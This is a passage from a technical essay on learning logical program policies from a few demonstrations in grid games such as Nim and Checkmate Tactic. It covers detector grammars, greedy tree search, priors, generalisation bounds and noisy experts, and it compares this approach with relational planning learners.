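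A policy in this system is an ordered list of rules, each pairing a class with an action, such as "pick up a clear block whose destination is ready". With 240,381 classes and three actions, the search had 721,143 candidate rules. It chose the rule that was wrong on the fewest examples, set aside the examples that rule covered, and repeated the process on the rest.

The same grammar can express the queen's clear path from adjacency alone. Let "down" be the step to the next cell diagonally below and to the left. The class of cells the queen can reach along that diagonal is then:

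- cells with the queen somewhere down the diagonal,
- except those with an occupied cell down the diagonal that itself has the queen further down.

"Somewhere down" is the closure of "down", so the expression works on any board with only one queen. Building it in Martín and Geffner's grammar means applying the rules more than a dozen times, and their search stopped at seven applications. The five-method language expresses nearly the same test in a short program. For this feature, the practical difference between the two languages is how soon a search would find it.

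Fern, Yoon and Givan took a similar approach in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (2006). They generated classes such as "the blocks that belong on top of a correctly built tower", also using closure, and arranged rules over them in an ordered list. Their examples came from the agent's own experience rather than from an expert. An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal, so they started it on problems produced by random walks, as they explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*.

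Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, also generated numerical features. One kind counts the objects in a class, and another measures the number of steps between two classes along a relation. Their rules describe how these numbers should change. To clear block x, for instance, let H mean "the gripper holds a block" and n be the number of blocks above x:

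- if not H and n > 0, make H true and reduce n;
- if H and n > 0, make H false and leave n unchanged.

The second rule prevents the agent from putting the block back above x, since that would increase n. A solver chooses the simplest set of features that lets it label some moves as good while meeting three conditions: every non-goal state has a good move, good moves lead to the goal, and moves that change the chosen features in the same way get the same label. If any policy over the generated features meets these conditions on the training instances, the solver will find one.

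The blocks world allows a rough comparison of the three systems that learned from solved problems or small instances.

| System | Training data | Results on larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| Khardon | 4,800 solved problems with 8 blocks | 60% solved at 15 blocks, 48% at 20 |
| Martín and Geffner | 50 solved problems with 5 blocks | 99.6% solved at 15 blocks, 99.0% at 25 |
| Martín and Geffner, after seven rounds of added examples | 1,288 state-action examples | All test problems solved, including some with 200 blocks |
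| Francès and colleagues | One or two instances with 5 blocks | All 100 test problems solved, with 10 to 30 blocks |

Francès and colleagues also proved their blocks-world policy correct for every number of blocks. They needed only one to three training instances for each of their nine task families. For example, they learned a policy for visiting every cell of a grid from a 3 × 3 grid.

These results show that a grammar over a few primitives can replace hand-designed relations and still transfer far. However, the systems may need more data than a logical program policy, because one training instance can contain much more than a demonstration. Martín and Geffner recorded every optimal action in each state they visited, whereas a demonstration records only one. Francès and colleagues gave the solver every reachable state and every possible move, or 1,161 moves for the single five-block instance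 of the clearing task. Their learner also needs a model of what each action does.

Martín and Geffner's policies were less stable than the table suggests. Their original policy failed on 9 of 1,000 five-block tests. When they added 17 examples from those failures and learned a new policy, success on 25 blocks fell from 99.0% to 38.4%, and it recovered fully only after several more rounds. A policy that looks nearly perfect can therefore depend heavily on which examples the learner got.

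Demonstrations can even hinder learning. Francès and colleagues point out that a set of features may support a good general policy even when no policy over those features reproduces the teacher's particular plans. A solver can avoid this problem by choosing its own moves, but a pure imitation learner can't.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) returns to sample plans, which an automatic planner generates. The new method handles millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features, while earlier solvers could handle only hundreds of features. Bonet and Geffner argue that mindless imitation prevents good generalisation, so their method adds a check that behaviour cloning lacks, requiring that no feature the policy uses can keep changing forever. In the clearing task, this rules out a policy that repeatedly picks up a block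 and puts it back above x.

They wanted larger pools partly because the usual grammars are too weak. According to Bonet and Geffner, such grammars capture only the logical features definable in first-order logic with two variables and counting. The formula with "between" relates three cells at once, so it isn't in this two-variable form. The diagonal version above avoids the restriction by using closure and relying on there being a single queen. Richer grammars would express more, but they also produce more candidates to search.

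Human designers still choose the starting vocabulary. In their 2026 tutorial, *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, Geffner and Bonet build features from the concepts and relations in a planning domain's description. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) reuses learned rules in later tasks, and its reinforcement-learning experiments use a blocks world whose states and actions are already defined as predicates. Silver and colleagues start from cell values and directions that they chose. Their system and the concept-language systems both generate features, but differ mainly in their primitives and the data they learn from.

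### The missing relational baseline

Silver and colleagues compared their method with neural networks and with a plain search over whole programs. They did not compare it with a relational learner, so they argue against relational learning without testing it. They also don't cite the work of Khardon, of Martín and Geffner, or of Fern, Yoon and Givan, whose systems are the hardest to reconcile with that argument.

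A direct experiment would use the same six games and the same demonstrations, and score every learner by how often it wins on new instances. It would vary only the features:

- cell contents and adjacency in eight directions;
- the same relations plus "aligned" and "between";
- classes generated from adjacency by a grammar with closure;
- the detectors of the five-method language.

All four versions should use the same method for combining features and the same preference for short ones. Otherwise, the benefits of a better search could be mistaken for those of a better language. Nim should be easy for all four versions. Checkmate Tactic should reveal differences between them, but only if the test boards are large enough. Its current boards are at most 20 cells wide, so a quantified formula five levels deep could in principle cover every distance using adjacency alone. Boards 100 cells wide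 would be a better test.

Testing the objection about labour requires new games, because anyone who already knows the six games can think of "between" or `scanning`. The researchers should fix all four vocabularies, ask someone else to design the new games, and count how many additions each vocabulary needs before its learner can win.

If "between" and "aligned" were enough for the relational learner to match the program policies, and the new games needed few additional relations, generating features would have little advantage. If the grammar with closure also matched the program policies, starting from adjacency alone, Silver and colleagues' five-method language would be one good feature generator among several. But if that grammar could express the winning policies and a search over it still failed to find them from five demonstrations, their language would have an advantage beyond expressiveness,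 probably because its useful features are shorter and the search reaches them earlier.

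## Finding a program that fits the demonstrations

Even when a language can express a winning policy, a search may take too long to find it. The Nim tactic joins six detectors with "and", "or" and "not", and a search that built whole policies from the grammar would have to try billions of them before reaching it. Silver and colleagues use the grammar to generate only the detectors, one at a time, starting with the simplest. After each new detector, a standard decision-tree learner tries to combine the detectors generated so far. For Nim, this takes about a second on a laptop.

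### The steps of the search

1. Turn the demonstrations into labelled examples. Each recorded state and click is a positive example. Every other click available in that state becomes an approximate negative example, called an anti-demonstration.
2. Generate the next detector from the grammar, going from the most probable to the least.
3. Run it on every example and add its answers, 1 or 0, as a new column in a table with one row per example.
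4. Fit a decision tree to the table five times, with five random seeds.
5. Convert each tree into a logical formula. Each path from the root to a leaf labelled 1 becomes an "and" clause, and "or" joins the clauses.
6. Score each resulting policy by multiplying its prior by the likelihood of the demonstrations.
7. Keep the 25 policies with the highest scores so far, and go back to step 2.

In the six grid games, the search stops after 10,000 detectors. The 25 surviving policies then choose each action by a weighted vote.

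The tree learner is greedy. Like the relational tree learners, it adds the best test at each branch and never revises an earlier choice. This makes it fast, but it may miss the smallest formula that fits the demonstrations.

### What makes a detector simple

The order in step 2 comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building programs that assigns a probability to every choice. A detector's prior is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it. Further choices can't raise this product, so a search that always extends the most probable unfinished program completes the detectors from most to least probable.

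Here is the calculation for two Nim detectors, treating "stick" and "empty" as the only values.

| Choice | "The clicked cell is a stick" | "The cell to its right is a stick" |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the click, not at an object | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift the pointer or not | 0.5 (no shift) | 0.5 (shift) |
| Choose the offset (1, 0) | not needed | 0.12375 |
| Check one cell instead of scanning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
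| Choose "stick" from two values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.0625 | about 0.0077 |

The probability of an offset of one cell to the right is 0.25 for a horizontal move, times 0.5 for right instead of left, times 0.99 for a distance of one cell. Each additional cell divides the probability by 100.

The off-board token is a third value, which reduces both priors by a third, to about 0.042 and 0.0052. With three values, the search begins like this:

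| What the detector checks | Number of detectors | Prior of each |
|---|---|---|
| The clicked cell | 3 | 0.042 |
| A cell chosen for its value | 9 | 0.014 |
| A neighbour of the clicked cell | 24 | 0.005 |
| A neighbour of a cell chosen for its value | 72 | 0.0017 |
| A line of cells from the click, by a simple scan | 72 | 0.0001 |

All the detectors in the Nim tactic are among the first 36. The first scan is number 109. In a game with nine values, it would be number 919 because the grammar would produce many more simple checks.

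The prior also favours detectors that work at any distance. With three values, a simple scan is about 200 times as probable as a check exactly three cells from the click. If the demonstrations fit both "there is a queen three cells away" and "there is a queen somewhere in this direction", the second has a much higher prior probability.

The algorithm computes a policy's prior by multiplying the priors of its detectors, counting each detector every time it appears. For the two-clause Nim tactic, the result is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹². Connectives do not affect the prior, so two policies that use the same detectors have the same prior even if one uses "and" where the other uses "or". The algorithm must rely on the demonstrations to choose between them.

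### One click in Nim

In one example, the board is 10 cells high and 2 wide, with seven sticks in the left column and four in the right. The expert clicks the fifth stick on the left, at (1, 5), leaving four sticks in each column. The board has 20 cells, so this click gives one positive example and 19 negative ones.

Suppose the search has generated its first 36 detectors. Three of the columns in its table look like this, with similar clicks grouped together:

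| Clicks | Number | Click is a stick | Right cell is empty | Cell diagonally below right is a stick | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left column, row 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left column, row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left column, rows 2–4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left column, rows 6–7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left column, rows 8–10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right column, rows 1–4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
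| Right column, rows 5–10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree learner tries each detector as the first test. "The click is a stick" leaves ten wrong clicks in the same group as the expert's, and "the right cell is empty" leaves five. "The cell diagonally below right is a stick" leaves three, fewer than any other detector, so it becomes the root of the tree. Of the four clicks in that group, only the expert's has an empty cell to its right. The tree is finished after two tests, and the policy is:

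```
at_action_cell(shifted((1, -1), cell_is_value(stick)))
and at_action_cell(shifted((1, 0), cell_is_value(empty)))
```

"The right cell is not a stick" would have worked equally well as the second test. The random seed breaks such ties, so five trees fitted to the same table can produce different policies.

This policy fits the click perfectly but would lose most games. It never clicks in the right column, because every cell to the right of that column is off the board. When the right column is taller, the policy usually clicks an empty cell on the left, which does nothing.

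Suppose the game continues with the opponent taking two sticks from the left, leaving 2 and 4. The expert levels the columns at 2 and 2, the opponent takes one from the right, and the expert levels them again at 1 and 1. The opponent takes the right stick, and the expert takes the last one. These moves add the missing cases, a state where the right column is taller and one where it is empty. The four expert clicks in the full game give four positive examples and 76 negatives.

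### Scoring the candidates

The likelihood is the probability that a policy would have produced the expert's clicks. It is the product of π(a | s) over all the demonstrated states. The opponent's replies have the same probability under every policy, so they don't affect the comparison.

If a policy allows m clicks in a state and the expert's click is one of them, that state contributes a factor of 1/m to the policy's likelihood. In the four states of this game, the board holds 11, 6, 3 and 1 sticks, so "click any stick" has a likelihood of 1/11 × 1/6 × 1/3 × 1, or 1/198. The full tactic allows only the winning click each time, so its likelihood is 1. The two-test policy has a likelihood of 0 because in the second state it allows a wrong click but not the expert's.

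A longer policy has a lower prior, so it must fit the demonstrations better than a shorter one to outscore it. After this one game, "click any stick" still scores over 100 million times as high as the full tactic, which would take the lead only after five such games. Yet Silver and colleagues show a Nim policy that was learned from two demonstrations and wins every test game.

Two parts of the algorithm help to explain this. The tree learner is unlikely to propose "click any stick", because only 4 of the 21 stick clicks in this game are positive, and a leaf containing all of them would get the majority label, 0. And even if that policy were among the 25, it would do little harm. The vote picks

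π*(s) = argmaxₐ Σ q(μ) μ(a | s), with the sum over the 25 policies μ,

where q(μ) is a policy's score divided by the total score of all 25. "Click any stick" adds the same amount to every stick, so a policy with a tiny weight can still decide which stick wins. Uniform policies, which fill the 25 places at the start, add the same amount to every action and have no effect on the result.

Silver and colleagues report that the vote performs modestly better than the MAP policy, the single highest-scoring policy. However, to understand the vote, a reader has to read 25 formulas instead of one.

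The search can also be viewed as variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is too hard to compute with the closest one of a simpler kind. Here the hard distribution is the posterior, the probability of every possible policy given the demonstrations, and the simpler one covers just 25 policies. The usual measure of the gap between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals −log Z with these weights, where Z is the total posterior probability of the 25 policies. Replacing one of them with a higher-scoring policy raises Z and so narrows the gap. The search may still miss the best 25, because it can only keep policies that the tree learner proposes.

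No policy can score higher than the prior of its least probable detector, because every other factor is at most 1. So the search can also stop, without missing anything, once the next detector's prior is below the lowest score among the 25. For a policy like the Nim tactic, this would take far more than 10,000 detectors, so in practice the fixed limit ends the search.

### Why search over detectors

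Silver and colleagues compared their algorithm with plain enumeration, which generates whole policies from a grammar that also includes "and", "or" and "not". Enumeration scores and mixes the policies in the same way as their algorithm, so it lacks only the tree learner.

They count 108 detectors of depth three for Nim, which matches the rows above the scans in the table of priors. From these they derive more than 13,506,156,000 policies with up to six detectors. That figure is far too low. It equals the number of ordered lists of one to five different detectors and leaves out the connectives. There are about 1.9 billion ways to choose six different detectors from 108. Each set allows 64 patterns of negation and 203 ways to group the detectors into clauses, for a total of about 25 trillion policies.

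Enumerating detectors instead of whole policies shortens the search because the probabilities of a policy's parts multiply. In a list sorted by probability, an item with probability p can have at most 1/p items ahead of it. That limit is 200 for a detector with a prior of 0.005, but over 800 billion for the whole Nim tactic, even before including the probabilities of the connectives. A search over detectors only has to continue until it reaches the least probable one it needs.

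The tree learner can then combine the detectors because a useful one usually helps on its own. In the worked example, the diagonal test alone removed 16 of the 19 wrong clicks. Plain enumeration can't build on partial progress in this way. A policy with five of the right detectors and one wrong one may forbid the expert's click and score zero, even though it is nearly correct.

With all 11 training demonstrations, the algorithm found a winning Nim policy after trying fewer than 100 detectors. After trying 100 programs, plain enumeration had found a policy that won about 45% of Nim test games, and after six hours it still had not found one that always won. Its policies never won in the other five games.

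Silver and colleagues also measured the MAP policies for five of the games, after the full 10,000 detectors.

| Game | Detectors needed to win | Detectors in the MAP policy | Deepest nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim | under 100 | 11 | 4 |
| Checkmate Tactic | under 1,000 | 23 | 3 |
| Chase | under 1,000 | 97 | 3 |
| Stop the Fall | under 10,000 | 17 | 4 |
| Reach for the Star | under 10,000 | 34 | 4 |
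| Fence In | under 10,000 | not measured | not measured |

A large policy is not necessarily hard to find. In Chase, where the player has to trap a rabbit against a wall, the policy contains 97 detectors, but the search needed fewer than 1,000 candidate detectors to find a winning policy. The Stop the Fall policy is much smaller but took longer to find. Silver and colleagues say the length of the search depends mainly on how deep the detectors are. Nim looks like an exception because its final policy was learned with 10,000 detectors available, including some deeper than the game requires.

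Silver and colleagues say that neural program synthesis, in which a trained network guides the enumeration, is limited in practice to programs with about 10 primitives. Their own search sometimes found policies with about 250. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their method works only for policies that split into detectors and a logical formula, while general program synthesis also has to handle programs that don't.

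### Taking the prior away

Silver and colleagues credit Alur, Radhakrishna and Udupa (2017) with an earlier, similar way of combining enumeration with greedy decision trees. They say it resembles their own method without the grammar prior. To measure how much the prior adds, Silver and colleagues tested two weakened versions of their method. "No Prior" gives every policy the same prior. "Sparsity Prior" penalises the number of detectors but ignores how complicated each one is. All versions used 11 demonstrations and 10,000 detectors, and played nine test instances of each game.

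| Game | Full prior | No Prior | Sparsity Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Checkmate Tactic | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Chase | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Stop the Fall | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Reach for the Star | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Many policies can fit a few demonstrations perfectly, and among 10,000 detectors some will match the expert's clicks by chance. Two policies that each allow only the expert's clicks have equal likelihoods, so without a prior, a tree built from obscure nested scans scores the same as one built from neighbouring cells. The sparsity prior favours fewer detectors, but it would still rank two convoluted detectors above three simple ones.

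The size of the prior's benefit is uncertain. Without a prior, Checkmate Tactic shows a clear loss of five games out of nine, but every other loss in the table is two games. In Stop the Fall, the sparsity prior did worse than no prior, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly luck. The weakened versions also presumably used the same 10,000 detectors, which the grammar had already selected for simplicity, so the experiment tests only the prior's role in scoring. Replacing the tree learner with a neural network on the same detectors reduced performance more than either change to the prior.

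Eberhardinger and colleagues weakened the prior for their fruit-gathering agents because very short detectors did not capture useful abstractions there. They multiplied the logarithm of the prior by 0.1, which would turn the Nim tactic's prior of 1.2 × 10⁻¹² into about 0.06. They also replaced the likelihood with the average reward that a policy earned over 100 runs. The score then depends on how well a policy performs, but computing it requires a reward and an environment to run the policy in, which a learner with only demonstrations does not have.

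### Where the search goes wrong

Every action the expert didn't take counts as wrong in the anti-demonstrations. When a fruit lies to the north-east, moving north and moving east are equally good, but the one the expert doesn't take becomes a false negative.

Silver and colleagues expect false negatives to be a small fraction of all the negatives. On a 20-cell board with two good clicks, for example, one negative in 19 is false. Even a small fraction can cause errors, though, because false negatives resemble the positive examples and tend to land in the same leaf. Suppose an expert chooses at random among three equally good actions, and no detector distinguishes them. Each state then adds one positive example and two false negatives to that leaf, so the majority label is 0 and the policy forbids all three good actions. If some detector does separate them by coincidence, the tree learner will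 use it, and the policy will include a distinction the expert never made.

The problem doesn't arise in Nim and Checkmate Tactic, because each step has only one right click. In Chase, the expert has to wait until the rabbit reaches a corner, and can do so equally well by clicking any grey wall. Chase also has by far the largest learned policy, though this may be a coincidence. *What to Represent, How to Act* assumes an expert with one preferred action per state in these games, and softens the penalty for allowing an action labelled as negative.

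Eberhardinger and colleagues found the original rule unusable for gathering fruit, so they counted an action as negative only if it took the agent further from the fruit. This removes the false negatives, but the researchers have to know the expert's goal. An equivalent rule for Nim would have to count only losing clicks as negative, and anyone who could write it would not need to learn the policy.

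The greedy tree also leaves redundant tests in the formula. One clause of the policy that Silver and colleagues learned for Stop the Fall requires the clicked cell to be empty and not to be a green button, though an empty cell can't be a button. This happens because a clause includes every test on the path to its leaf, even when a later test makes an earlier one unnecessary. Eberhardinger and colleagues found a similar clause, which checks that the action is "pick up" and then that it is not a move east, west or south.

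Redundant tests lower a policy's score without changing what it does. Adding an unnecessary check of a neighbouring cell to a Nim policy divides its prior by about 200. Silver and colleagues suggest pruning the policies afterwards or using a different learner for the formula. Pruning would require care, since a test that is unnecessary in every demonstrated state can still matter on a new board. In the one-click example, the data didn't require a check that the clicked cell was a stick, but in the full tactic that check keeps the policy from clicking empty cells.

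Finally, the search can run out of detectors before it finds the one it needs. In Breakout, Silver and colleagues found that the search needed at least 120,000. When a search fails, you can't tell whether the missing detector is the next one in line, a million places further on, or impossible to write in the language. More data doesn't solve this either, and Eberhardinger and colleagues found no program when they supplied too many demonstrations.

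One way around the limit is to use the demonstrations to generate detectors. The enumeration ignores the demonstrations, so it produces the same detectors in the same order for any two games with the same cell values. The language model in *What to Represent, How to Act* reads the demonstrations first, and the system often needs 10 to 100 times fewer features to perform about as well as enumeration from the hand-designed language.

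## How many demonstrations are needed, and of what quality

With all 11 training demonstrations, Silver and colleagues learned policies that won every test instance of all six grid games. They also report that five demonstrations or fewer can be enough for a perfect score in every game, but this depends on which demonstrations the learner gets, and it rests on nine test instances per game. A single demonstration is two clicks long in Checkmate Tactic and 500 frames long in Breakout.

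### Six games with twenty instances each

The games share a format, a grid of cells with one click per step, but need different tactics.

| Game | What the expert does | Instances | Demonstrations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim | Levels the two columns until it takes the last stick | Generated, 2 to 20 rows | 2 |
| Checkmate Tactic | Selects the white queen and moves it between the two kings | Generated, 5 to 20 cells each way, in four orientations | 5 |
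| Chase | Waits until a rabbit reaches a corner, walls it in, then walks a stick figure to it | Made by hand | 4 |
| Stop the Fall | Stacks blocks under a parachutist to keep the landing clear of fire, then presses a button that turns on gravity | Made by hand | 3 |
| Reach for the Star | Builds stairs to a star and walks a robot up them | Generated, star 2 to 11 rows above the robot | 5 |
| Fence In | Builds a row of fences that shuts in a sheep | Made by hand | 1 |

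The last column gives the number of demonstrations used to learn the example policy that Silver and colleagues illustrate for each game. In each of the first five games, the policy won all nine test instances. For Fence In, they say only that the policy generalises to many new instances.

Each game has 11 training instances and 9 test instances. A policy fails an instance if it hasn't reached the goal after 60 steps, with no partial credit. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of training data by varying the number of demonstrations from 1 to 10. For each number, they drew ten different training sets from the 11 training instances, ran the search to 10,000 detectors on each set, and scored the results on the test instances.

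### The average training set and the best one

They report both the mean and the maximum over the ten training sets. The mean estimates how well the learner does with randomly chosen demonstrations, and the maximum estimates how well it does when an expert teacher picks the most useful ones. The claim about five demonstrations is based on the maximum, so it means that at least one of the ten sets they tried, out of 462 possible sets of five, was good enough, not that any five demonstrations will do.

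In Nim, some demonstrations teach more than others. The language has no built-in left-right symmetry, so the learner needs to see what the expert does when the left column is taller and when the right column is. Once the expert has levelled the columns, every reply loses, so we can assume the opponent clicks a stick uniformly at random. If the shorter column starts with ten sticks, the expert makes about four clicks in an average game, and in about 18% of games they are all in the same column. If it starts with one stick, the expert makes only two clicks, and half the time they are in the same column, so a good teacher would avoid these games.

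Checkmate Tactic has the same problem with orientation. Five random boards include all four orientations only 23% of the time. A learner may not need all four, since a clause requiring pieces both above and below the clicked cell could cover two of them. But if the kings are in a vertical line on all five boards, the learner has no evidence about horizontal lines.

### What nine wins in a row can show

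A policy that wins each new instance with probability p wins nine in a row with probability p⁹, which is 5% when p is about 0.72. Nine wins out of nine therefore support a success rate above about 72%, at 95% confidence. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends this exact calculation over the common practice of reporting the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, which would give an interval of zero width at 100% after nine wins out of nine.

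The calculation assumes that the learner commits to a policy before anyone looks at the test results. Taking the maximum over ten training sets breaks this assumption because it uses the test results to choose the policy. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% risk among the ten candidates, which lowers the supported success rate to about 56%. The correction matters because if ten policies each won 80% of instances independently, at least one would win all nine with probability 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because the real policies all faced the same nine instances and so their results were not independent.

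The results with all 11 demonstrations don't have this problem, because each game had only one training set. The policies learned from those sets won all 54 test instances, which supports an average success rate of more than about 94.6% across the six games. The evidence that the method works is therefore stronger for 11 demonstrations than for five.

More testing would have been easy for three of the six games, Nim, Checkmate Tactic and Reach for the Star, because a generator can produce any number of boards for them. A single policy must win 59 games in a row to support a success rate above 95%. This calculation is only a rough guide for the other three games, because their instances were made by hand and are not a random sample.

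### The Occam bound

Short programs can generalise from little data, according to the standard explanation in learning theory, because there are few of them, so a bad one is unlikely to fit the examples by luck. Karlin (2017) proves this for yes-or-no rules in the lecture notes *CSE 522*. The proof uses a description length L in bits, an acceptable error rate ε, and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails.

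1. A program with an error rate above ε gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. At most 2ᴸ programs have descriptions shorter than L bits.
3. The probability that any bad program among them fits all m examples is therefore at most 2ᴸ e^(−εm).
4. This is at most δ if m is large enough:

m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The required number of examples grows only in proportion to L, even though the number of programs doubles with each extra bit.

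The Nim tactic is roughly 50 bits long. Its prior of 1.2 × 10⁻¹² corresponds to about 40 bits for the detectors, and specifying how to negate and group them takes roughly another 14. With L = 50 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (34.7 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 750 examples.

Five demonstrations of at most 60 steps each contain at most 300 expert actions. The usual number is far smaller. For example, five demonstrations of Checkmate Tactic contain ten actions. The steps of one game are also not independent examples, because each state follows from the one before. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption behind such results, and says anyone who applies them must judge whether it holds.

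An error rate of 5% per step would also be far too high for a long game in which one mistake loses, because the policy would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 steps without one.

So the guarantee does not explain the results. Langford shows that a cleverer proof can't explain them either without further information. For any prior and any number of examples, he constructs a learning problem on which the bound is nearly exact. If five demonstrations are enough for these games, the reason must be something specific to the games and the language.

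### A prior that suits the task

The bound covers the worst case, in which every wrong program is only slightly wrong. But most wrong programs in the grid games are badly wrong, so each expert click rules out a large share of them. On a 12 by 12 board, a program that picked one cell at random would match a given click with probability 1/144. If there were 2⁵⁰ such programs, the chance that any of them matched ten expert clicks would be less than one in three million.

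Some incorrect programs are harder to rule out than random ones. They may be right in most of the demonstrated states for the wrong reason, or right in all of them but incomplete, like a Nim policy that handles only one column. The learner picks the correct program over these only if the prior ranks it higher or the demonstrations include a case that distinguishes them. A prior suits a task when the programs that transfer are among the simplest that fit the demonstrations.

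The policies' sizes fit this account fairly well. For each game, Silver and colleagues counted the detectors in the highest-scoring policy learned from all 11 demonstrations.

| Game | Detectors in the policy | Demonstrations in the illustrated example |
|---|---|---|
| Fence In | 9 | 1 |
| Nim | 11 | 2 |
| Stop the Fall | 17 | 3 |
| Checkmate Tactic | 23 | 5 |
| Reach for the Star | 34 | 5 |
| Chase | 97 | 4 |

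Bigger policies generally needed more demonstrations, but Chase was the exception. False negatives among the anti-demonstrations may have made the Chase policy larger than the tactic requires. Six games are too few to establish a trend, and the policies learned from the smaller training sets may have had different sizes.

A prior can also look better than it is. Langford stresses that the learner must fix the prior before seeing the training examples. Silver and colleagues use one language for all six games, which limits how closely they could have fitted it to any one of them. But they also chose the games, and if they designed the language with those games in mind, it contains information about the solutions that isn't counted in the 50 bits.

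Large pretrained models are another source of priors. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, start from the same bound and note that searching all short programs is impractical, since even 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten give 10²⁰ candidates. Instead, they have a language model propose programs, run each one, and keep the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. From 200 labelled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule for tasks such as testing whether a number is prime, and the programs kept working on inputs far longer than those in the training data. A policy learner may have only five demonstrations, and holding any back would leave even fewer to learn from.

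Robots have learned from even fewer demonstrations when most of the knowledge they needed was already in place. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) gave a robot arm one to three demonstrations of a household task, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) proposes Python programs that describe what the person was trying to achieve. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrated behaviour would be if that were the goal. The score is also higher for programs that make the demonstration likely compared with plausible alternatives, which lowers the score of vague goals that almost any behaviour would satisfy.

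The success rate was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration, and 28 points higher with three, than for systems in which a vision-language model plans without this inference. The robot already knew how to pick up, move and place objects, so the demonstrations only had to convey the goal.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The Occam bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it does not cover the drift into unfamiliar states that weakens behaviour cloning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that with this drift, the bound on regret, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert, grows with the square of the task's length.

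The square comes from a worst case. Suppose that a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and that after one mistake it gets everything wrong. A mistake at the first of T steps ruins all T, a mistake at the second ruins T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1) / 2

For 60 steps and an error rate of 1%, this is 18.3 wrong steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be 0.6.

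Ross and Bagnell reduced the problem by gradually passing control from the expert to the learner over several training episodes, so that the learner practises in the states its own actions lead to. But this requires an expert who is available throughout training, and a handful of recordings can't show what the expert would do in new states.

However, a longer task doesn't always need more demonstrations. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and count each whole game as one example, which a policy gets wrong if it departs from the expert anywhere in the game. The proof of the Occam bound works as before, so about 750 independent games are enough to find a policy that matches the expert from start to finish in 95% of new games, however long the games are. For a game that the player either wins or loses, this is all that matters, because a policy that never departs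 from the expert never has to recover.

This way of counting is also consistent with independence, since separate games can be independent. But it widens the gap between theory and experiment, because the number to compare with 750 is now five.

Program policies have an advantage here that the bounds don't reflect. A network trained on examples often keeps a small error rate everywhere, but a program that contains the complete tactic has no errors to accumulate. However, a program missing one clause can fail in a large share of games.

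### Experts who make mistakes

All the results so far come from perfect experts. With the basic scoring rule, a single bad click can ruin the search by giving the correct policy a likelihood of zero. To handle imperfect experts, Silver and colleagues assume that the expert follows the policy with probability 1 − ε and clicks a random cell with probability ε. Here ε is an assumed noise rate, not an error rate. Each demonstrated click then contributes

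(1 − ε) π(a | s) + ε / |A|

to the likelihood, where |A| is the number of available actions. An unexplained click lowers the score but no longer eliminates the policy.

They tested this in Nim with 2 to 16 demonstrations, using values of ε from 0 to 1, and three kinds of expert:

- an expert who always follows the levelling tactic;
- an expert who clicks a random cell 20% of the time;
- an expert who clicks a random stick 20% of the time.

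Clicking a random stick damages a demonstration more than clicking a random cell. A click on an empty cell changes nothing, so the expert can continue as before. But one click on the wrong stick leaves the expert with no winning click for the rest of the game, which spoils the remaining demonstration.

With ε = 0, the search ran out of detectors before it found a policy that fit the noisy demonstrations. When ε was too high, performance dropped sharply for all three experts, including the perfect one. A very small positive ε worked consistently well, even though the true noise rate was 20%.

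A calculation for a board with 20 cells helps explain this. If ε is 0.1, treating a click as noise multiplies a policy's score by about 0.1/20, or 1/200. Adding one detector that checks a neighbouring cell also divides the score by about 200. Adding two detectors to explain one more click therefore doesn't raise the score, even when those detectors belong to the real tactic. With few demonstrations, the learner selects a policy that is too simple and treats the rest of the expert's behaviour as noise, as Silver and colleagues saw when they inspected the policies. At ε = 1, the policy has no effect on the likelihood, so the prior alone determines which policy scores highest.

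If ε is 0.0001, dismissing a click divides the score by 200,000. If two neighbour checks can explain the click, adding them divides the score by only about 40,000, so explaining the click scores higher. If three checks are necessary, they divide the score by 8 million, and dismissing the click scores higher. Random clicks rarely have a short explanation, so the learner tends to ignore them and keep the tactic.

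In principle, the true noise rate should be the best setting for ε if the prior is also accurate. A much smaller value works well, which suggests that the prior penalises long policies too heavily for so little data, and that a tiny ε compensates by giving each click more weight. Silver and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the noise term helps mainly because it stops the search from discarding policies that nearly match the demonstrations. Both explanations may be right. The result is convenient because someone with real demonstrations rarely knows the noise rate.

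The experiment covers only one game, and random clicks are an easy kind of noise for a learner to handle. People make systematic mistakes, such as always reacting late, and a learner might well find a short program that reproduces them.

### One demonstration of Breakout

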